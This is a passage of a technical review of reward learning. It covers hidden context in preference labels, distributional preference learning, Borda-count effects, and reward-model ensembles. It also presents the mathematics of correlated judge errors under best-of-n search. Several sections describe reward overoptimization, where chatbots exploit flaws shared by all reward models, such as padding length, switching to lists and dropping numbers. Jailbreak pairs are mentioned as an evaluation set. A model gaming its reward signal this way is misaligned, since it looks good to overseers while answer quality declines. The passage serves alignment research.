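For patient $n$ at time $t$, $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state and $a_{nt}$ is the doctor's action. The policy $\pi^{*}_{r_\theta}$ is optimal for the inferred reward, $z_n$ adjusts that reward for patient $n$, and $\zeta$ is how much mismatch the researchers will accept. In practice, the algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains all the patients. It then holds that function fixed and adds the smallest individual adjustments that account for the remaining differences.

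In simple navigation tasks, the total adjustment averaged 1.2 per episode when one hidden yes-or-no fact governed one decision, 1.1 when one fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed the two decisions. The adjustments occurred mainly where the paths divided. In a cancer simulator, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

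They also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With time as the only recorded variable, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding variables that hardly predicted the doctors' decisions left it almost unchanged at 13.56, and adding all the recorded variables reduced it to 5.63. The remainder may reflect bedside observations that were never recorded. It may equally reflect doctors' mistakes or disagreements, which the method counts as missing information because it assumes near-optimal decisions. The same ambiguity arose with Bobu and colleagues' robot arm when a demonstration fitted none of its candidate rewards. The size of the adjustment also depends on technical settings, so it can rank versions of one dataset, but there is no natural threshold for raising an alarm.

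This method has an advantage over delphic uncertainty in detecting a misspecified reward because it infers the reward from the doctors' choices. If doctors withheld treatment A from patients prone to lasting pain, and the dataset did not identify those patients, explaining the choices would require individual adjustments to the inferred reward, even though the recorded reward omitted pain. If they avoided A for everyone, the shared reward function would account for this and the adjustments would stay small, but a designer could still notice that the inferred reward ranked A lower than the written one did. If the doctors did not know about the pain, their choices would not reflect it.

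## Preference labels that depend on unrecorded context

In the treatment data, an unrecorded fact about the patient influenced what the doctors chose. Similarly, when people compare two answers from a chatbot, their choice may depend on who they are or which instructions they received, and the training data often record neither.

Developers collect such comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues explain, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to people's choices. If answer $a$ has reward $r(a)$ and answer $b$ has reward $r(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

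$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

A difference of 1 means that people choose $a$ about 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Only differences between rewards affect these percentages, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

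The model gives each answer only one reward, so it fits a split vote by giving the two answers nearly equal rewards, even if the vote is split because people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied, a fact that only they knew, or a lapse of judgement.

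Their opening example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total, and the information is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each of the others. Including it is worth $0.2\times 20 - 0.8\times 1 = 3.2$ per user on average. The labels show only that 80 per cent of people prefer the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. As with the hospital robot's choice of corridor, more data only make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

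### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in this way ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For a set of options $\mathcal{A}$, it is the average probability of winning a comparison:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

A comparison of an option with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

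The Borda count can also rank one answer above another that the majority prefers. The table applies a numerical example from their proof to three answers the chatbot could give.

| | Detailed plan | Short summary | Link to a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of users | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of users | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of users | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
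| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The plan has by far the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of users prefer it to each alternative. The reward model still ranks the summary first, because 90 per cent of users prefer the summary to the link. Labellers can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who want the plan all said they preferred the link to the summary, the summary's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the plan would win.

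Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of options' average utilities from comparisons that omit this context. Their proof uses a case in which one option is worth 0 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the second option were worth 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1, but the labels would still split evenly. The recovered order is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option.

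The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers include. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They estimated utilities from answers to 1,519 survey questions. For 306 questions, changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

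### Predicting a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives every option a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of a choice becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

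where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values.

For a whole dataset, they calculate the share of the variation in utility that the visible options explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ suggests that hidden context has a large influence. For a single option, a high variance suggests the same.

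This variance measures the spread in the labels, not disagreement between models trained on the same data. It is aleatoric uncertainty, like the variance of 104 in the rewards of the hospital robot that could not see patients. More data make the estimate of the variance more precise but do not reduce the variance to zero. Disagreement in an ensemble of reward models, by contrast, could be zero if every model predicted that 80 per cent of people prefer the answer without the grant.

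A synthetic experiment shows how comparisons can reveal the spread in an option's utility. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth $a$, while options of 0.8 or more were worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip.

Option 0.6 always beats 0.1 and always loses to 0.7, so its utility must lie between theirs. Option 0.9 beats both 0.1 and 0.7 exactly half the time, which no single fixed utility can explain. Distributional preference learning predicted a high variance only for options above 0.8, where the coin flip mattered. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.8 for option 0.7 and 0.5 for option 0.9, even though option 0.9 is worth more on average.

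### Helpful and harmless answers

The larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. A reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the criterion as an input. In the original dataset, however, it could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion more thoroughly, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

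With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but the combined labels scored 0.53 in the first version, and the harmlessness labels alone scored 0.53 in the second. The measure can compare similar datasets, but it has no natural threshold for flagging mixed criteria.

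They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. For each of 187 pairs of answers, they checked whether the harmful answer scored higher than the safe one. On harmless prompts, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people had judged more helpful. The risk-averse versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted utilities instead of the mean.

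| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

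The improvement came from penalizing spread. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used the mean of their predicted distributions. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a 1st percentile of about −1.5, so it ranks below a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whose 1st percentile is about −0.2. In the best case, failures fell from 47 with the ordinary model to 25. The test covered only the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

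Risk aversion worked here because the disputed answers were the harmful ones. It would not help in the Pell Grant example. The 1st percentile is −1 for including the information and 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious system would also leave it out, even with a perfect estimate of the distribution. The high variance would still be useful to a developer who investigated why users disagreed, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend.

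### A factor that every labeller ignores

The variance can rise only if some labellers respond to the missing factor. Suppose two answers contain code, and the more elegant one has a security flaw that no labeller notices. Everyone prefers the elegant answer, and its predicted variance stays low. If one labeller in 100 spots the flaw, the elegant answer wins 99 per cent of its comparisons, a result that a few misplaced clicks could also produce.

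The HH-RLHF results contain a version of this problem. People who labelled for helpfulness were not choosing the more harmless answer. Their labels had the highest $r^2$ in both versions, and so the weakest sign of hidden context. Yet the ordinary model trained on these labels favoured the harmful answer in more than half of the jailbreak pairs. Harmfulness produced spread only after the researchers added labels that took it into account.

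### Hidden factor or careless labelling

One cannot tell from a high variance alone what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count human error as a form of hidden context, so their method does not try to separate it from other forms. In the synthetic experiment, the results for pairs with one option above 0.8 and one below it would have been the same if labellers had guessed on those pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the method on two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. Most of the disagreements they examined came from differences in taste or unclear prompts, not labelling errors. But predicted variance was a poor indicator of disagreement. With the original training method, a score based on the mean and variance identified strongly divided pairs with an AUC of 0.549 on one dataset and 0.573 on the other, where 0.5 is chance.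 Better training raised these figures to 0.615 and 0.582, and a model trained on individual ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on the second dataset. These scores do not measure whether a model can identify the cause of a disagreement.

The results may be weak partly because comparisons do not determine the variance. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. In their experiments, the predicted means and variances were also strongly correlated, so the variance added little information. They set the scale by labelling whether each answer exceeded each of two quality thresholds. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean and standard deviation must both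 be about 1.

The extra labels weakened the correlation. When the researchers used the model to pick the best of several answers, scoring by a lower percentile led to picks that a separate reward model scored higher. The thresholds help measure the spread, but they don't show whether it comes from a hidden factor or from carelessness.

Other recent methods each assume one explanation from the start. *MiCRo* (2025) models the labellers as a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assumes a single true reward that labellers follow with varying reliability.

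Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels for a pair are not enough to determine why the labellers disagree if they must always choose one answer. The table shows three ways a vote could split evenly.

| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a view but wavers at random | 50% | 50% |
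| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% |

Asking the same person twice distinguishes lasting disagreement from momentary noise. Half of the labels differ between people in every row, but each person sticks to one answer only in the second row. Allowing people to answer "no preference" separates the third case from the first. Saravanan and colleagues have so far tested these checks only on synthetic data. Shirali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about utilities. The usual kinds of estimator cannot recover the variance in utilities across groups of users from anonymous data, but they can if each person labels two comparisons.

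Predicted variance alone has therefore not been shown to separate a hidden factor from careless labelling, and with anonymous forced choices it cannot do so in general. Many datasets also lack the repeated labels that would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They proved that the number of repeats needed per user and task to rank chatbots by average utility grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two chatbots, so halving the gap adds a roughly fixed number of repeats.

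Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases, so the inconsistent labels had not averaged out. They also identify a kind of hidden context that repeating questions cannot reveal. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both are consistent, so their disagreement looks like a lasting difference in values, but clearer instructions might remove it.

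## Ensembles of reward models for language models

Even with careful labellers, a reward model only approximates what people prefer, and training a chatbot against it tends to expose its errors. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or merely overrated. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the real quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

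The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model the chatbot started as. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including those that would improve the answers.

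An ensemble could make the caution more selective. Most ensembles in the earlier sections estimated values under a fixed reward function. Here the reward function is estimated from limited data, so several reward models trained on the same comparisons can score the same answer differently. Many methods treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, so an answer's value equals its reward. Disagreement among reward models is then also value uncertainty.

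### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of an ensemble into one reward:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

The first is the mean, the second is the worst case, and the third is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies them to three invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

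| Answer | True quality | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated by one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Overrated by every model | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one, while the two cautious rules rank the sound one above the second. All three rules rank the worst answer first.

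Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde R=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean score, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. The second answer's scores are far from normal. At $\beta=1$ ($\lambda=0.5$), the exact formula gives 1.2, while the variance rule gives −2.5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. A variance estimated from only five models also has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty is only as informative as the reward distribution behind it.

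### What the ensembles gained

Asking people to judge every answer during training would be expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a set-up introduced by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model, the gold model, replaces people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then measures how good the chatbot's answers really are. It had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

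They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single proxy with clean labels, and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

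When the researchers trained the chatbot with PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The variance within the ensemble also changed as a useful warning should. When the chatbot trained on the mean score, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20 per cent. Training on the mean had apparently moved the chatbot towards answers that some proxies overrated and others did not.

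In this design, however, the labels omit nothing that matters, because the gold model is the true reward by definition and the added noise is random. The proxies can go wrong because they are small, have too little data or learn from noisy labels. The experiment therefore supports ensembles as a defence against errors in learning an objective, but it does not test whether they help when the labels ignore a decisive factor.

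### Later results in favour of uncertainty penalties

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also found a clear benefit. Instead of subtracting the variance from the score, they used it to weight the penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The method penalises the chatbot only lightly for moving towards answers on which the reward models agree, but heavily for moving towards disputed ones. The experiment compared 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 trained with this method and 80 trained with an ordinary penalty, using an ensemble of ten reward models and a larger separate model as the true reward. The estimated risk of ending up worse than the starting model was 29 per cent with the ordinary penalty and 5 per cent with the new method. The average reward did not differ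 significantly (0.34 with the new method and 0.31 without it), so the gain was in reliability. Some of that gain may have come from a stronger penalty overall, since the weights also change the penalty's average size.

Risk also fell in all six of their tests with larger chatbots, by 5 to 29 percentage points. In those tests, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each answer, and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range. Their mathematical guarantee similarly assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with a mean of zero. Both choices rule out an error that all the reward models share.

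Methods that need less compute have also worked. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that has three output heads, and this reduced overoptimization compared with a single model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a single model to predict a distribution of rewards from ordinary comparisons and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The chatbot trained with it improved for more steps before its performance declined, and it had the highest win rate among the methods compared.

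But other designs can do better than an ensemble. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with eight specialized parts per layer, then merged the parts into one network. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, two of the three versions generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles using any of Coste and colleagues' three rules. The gold scores still declined after their peak, so some overoptimization remained.

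### Reward models with a common origin

An earlier experiment gave reason to doubt that disagreement among ensemble members identifies errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to judge summaries of Reddit posts. All the members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a new random last layer and was trained on a different random half of the data.

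They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. From each random batch of 16 comparisons, the program picked the one the ensemble members disagreed on most, until it had 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly picked comparisons.

This could be due to poor uncertainty estimates or to a dataset in which all comparisons are about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. They knew the exact probability of each of these labels, so they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13 per cent of the variation in error. The predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated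 on average, which shows that calibration alone is not enough to identify which predictions to distrust. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that suspicion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half of the time.

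They then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a finetune ensemble share their pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while the members of a pretrain ensemble have different pretraining seeds. When the largest reward models picked the summaries, a larger evaluator rated the pretrain ensemble's choice above the starting model's summary 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for a finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for an average single model. With reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with pretrain ensembles.

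Neither kind of ensemble prevented the chatbots from exploiting flaws that the members shared. The researchers found several by comparing the outputs before and after training on a pretrain ensemble:

| Task | What changed | In the preference data | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list format | About 8% of answers | About 50% of answers |
| Summaries of posts | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer than rejected ones | Twice the length before training |
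| Factually accurate summaries | Numbers | – | Far fewer numbers, and shorter summaries |

The labels partly explain the longer summaries, since people slightly favoured length and training exaggerated this preference. The lists are more surprising because people showed no general preference for them. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, yet the ensemble and three of its five members each raised the share to about half. For factual summaries, all the reward models favoured short texts without numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain an error.

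Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles, which estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the chatbot's answers into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They recommend measures that account for distance from the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this by penalizing answers whose internal features lie far from those of the starting model's answers. Such a penalty could respond to a sudden rise in lists even if every reward model scored them highly, but it could also discourage an unusual answer that is better.

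An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models may miss some overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator shared its training data with the ensembles, and they found more overoptimization when they used a language model that had never had access to those data. Fu and Xue's gold model also shared its preference data with the reward models, so it could have missed flaws that came from the data.

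### Risk and disagreement as two parts of one error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) give the mathematics behind such failures in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose each scoring model, which they call a judge, gives an answer of true quality $q$ the score $q+e_j$, where $e_j$ is judge $j$'s error. Across the possible answers to a prompt, each judge's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$.

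The error of the mean score is $\bar e = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$. Its variance contains $J$ terms for the individual judges and $J(J-1)$ terms for pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The true quality is part of every score and cancels, which leaves

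$$D=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j^2-\bar e^{\,2}.$$

The first term on the right averages $\sigma^2$ and the second averages $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, so the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2-\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so if each judge's errors stay the same size, a higher correlation raises the risk and lowers the disagreement by the same amount. The table gives both values for five judges with $\sigma=1$, along with the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate.

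| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the error variance triples while disagreement falls by more than three quarters. A developer who picked the panel with the least disagreement would therefore pick the one with the higher error variance. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.8 the error variance stays above 0.8 however many judges there are.

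How does this fit with Coste and colleagues' success? Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent individual part $u_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

If the reward models' individual errors are larger for some kinds of answers, the models disagree more on those answers, and penalizing disagreement helps. This is probably what happened when single proxies overrated an answer. If the error the models share is larger for some answers, the risk rises but disagreement stays the same.

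### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A better statistic than the variance might seem able to detect the shared part. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can if it uses only the judges' scores. Take any function $h$ of the answers that averages zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q'=q+h,\qquad e_j'=e_j-h,\qquad q'+e_j'=q+e_j.$$

Every score stays the same, so every statistic computed from the scores stays the same, although the shared error has changed by $h$.

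Suppose five judges all score answers with lists 2 points higher than similar answers without them. The answers with lists may really be 2 points better, or they may be no better and every judge overrates them by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so scoring a million more answers would not distinguish them. The treatment data had the same problem, because more than one possible world was compatible with the data. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

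### How much a search can exploit

An error in the mean score does the most damage when a system searches for high scores. Suppose it generates $K$ answers and returns the one with the highest mean score, and let $z_k$ be the error in the mean score of answer $k$. Afrin and Shihab assume that these errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$, this gives

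$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The score of the returned answer therefore overstates its quality by at most that amount on average. The returned answer is worse than the best of the $K$ candidates by at most twice that amount on average. If the judges overrate all answers to a prompt equally, the overstatement grows but the same answer is returned.

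With five judges, $\sigma=1$ and 32 normally distributed candidate errors, the limit on overstatement is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.4 at a correlation of 0.8. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,024 raises these limits by only 41 per cent, to 2.0 and 3.4. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average overstatement never exceeded the limit.

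The slow growth is not guaranteed when a chatbot is trained against the judges. The bound applies to candidates from a fixed source, or to a search that adapts to earlier scores as long as the errors stay centred on zero and thin-tailed at every step. Training can violate this condition by moving the chatbot towards answers that all the judges overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues' lists may be an example.

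### Outside quality measures

A developer could compare the judges with an outside measure, such as a stronger reward model, and treat the differences as errors. But the outside measure has errors of its own. If it equals $q+\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting it from the mean score gives $\bar e-\eta$, whose variance is $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\tau^2$. The same $\eta$ appears in every judge's estimated error, so it leaves the disagreement between judges unchanged and looks exactly like an error they share.

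With two outside measures, the developer can remove this noise. If their errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, one measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such measures gave 0.623.

Independence is hard to guarantee, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. If both measures overrate the same answers as the panel, the subtraction cancels the error, and the panel looks safer than it is. This would happen if two groups of reviewers both missed the security flaw in the elegant code from the previous section.

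### Tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab's main test with real models used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and five reward models from three model families scored them. The researchers reserved 120 problems for the final comparison. Only 3 per cent of the answers were correct, and 41 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer.

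| Rule for combining the five judges | Problems where the chosen answer was correct |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, a method that models hidden causes of shared error | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Worst case | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% |

None of the other rules differed significantly from the plain mean. The difference between 10.0 and 10.8 per cent is one problem out of 120, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for the uncertainty penalty. Using five judges raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge and significantly reduced the overstatement of scores.

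In another test, a panel of four judges was only as accurate as about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured the judges' errors against a separate reward model. By their own argument, noise in that model could have made the judges look more alike than they are. But if the model shared some of the judges' errors, those errors would not have shown up, and the panel would have looked better than it is.

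The outside measures were themselves unreliable. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders. Developers depend most on such measures for these prompts, where no program can check the answer.

Afrin and Shihab also developed a way to calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage from search using two outside measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but useless, because it never fell below the largest error possible on the scoring scale. The median estimated error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample added about 0.61. They calculated that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

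Finally, they tried selecting training prompts by disagreement, much as Gleave and Irving had selected comparisons. Over three training runs, a separate judge's score was 0.023 higher than with random selection, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to show whether the method helps.

### Ensembles of value functions trained on one reward

Much of this analysis also applies to the Q-functions of the earlier sections, but for them the shared error is built in. Let the recorded reward be the true reward plus an error $\delta$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, values are sums of rewards, so the value under the recorded reward is

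$$\tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\Delta^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad \Delta^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_0+\gamma\delta_1+\gamma^2\delta_2+\cdots\big].$$

If every ensemble member estimates this value, member $j$ returns $Q^{\pi}+\Delta^{\pi}+u_j$, where $u_j$ is its own estimation error. All members share the term $\Delta^{\pi}$, so it cancels from their disagreement. More data shrinks $u_j$ but leaves $\Delta^{\pi}$ unchanged, so the correlation between the members' total errors approaches 1 and their disagreement approaches zero.

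For the hospital robot whose reward ignored the patients, $\Delta$ is 10 for corridor A, so the members of a well-trained ensemble would all converge to a value that is 10 too high.

The identification argument applies unchanged, with the reward error as $h$. The search bound applies to an agent that chooses among $K$ plans only if the distribution of $\Delta$ across plans has the thin tails the proof requires and $v$ includes the variance of $\Delta$. A single wrongly rewarded plan that looks far better than all the others would violate the thin-tail assumption.

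Reward models with different pretraining can extrapolate differently from comparisons to new answers. This benefit does not carry over to Q-functions, which are all trained on the same recorded reward for each step. Even with different networks or starting weights, differences between their predictions cannot show whether that reward is right. In bootstrapped DQN, each head estimates the value of its own policy, so the heads can differ for longer. But they still predict the recorded return, and their predictions do not separate the true reward from the error in the recorded one.

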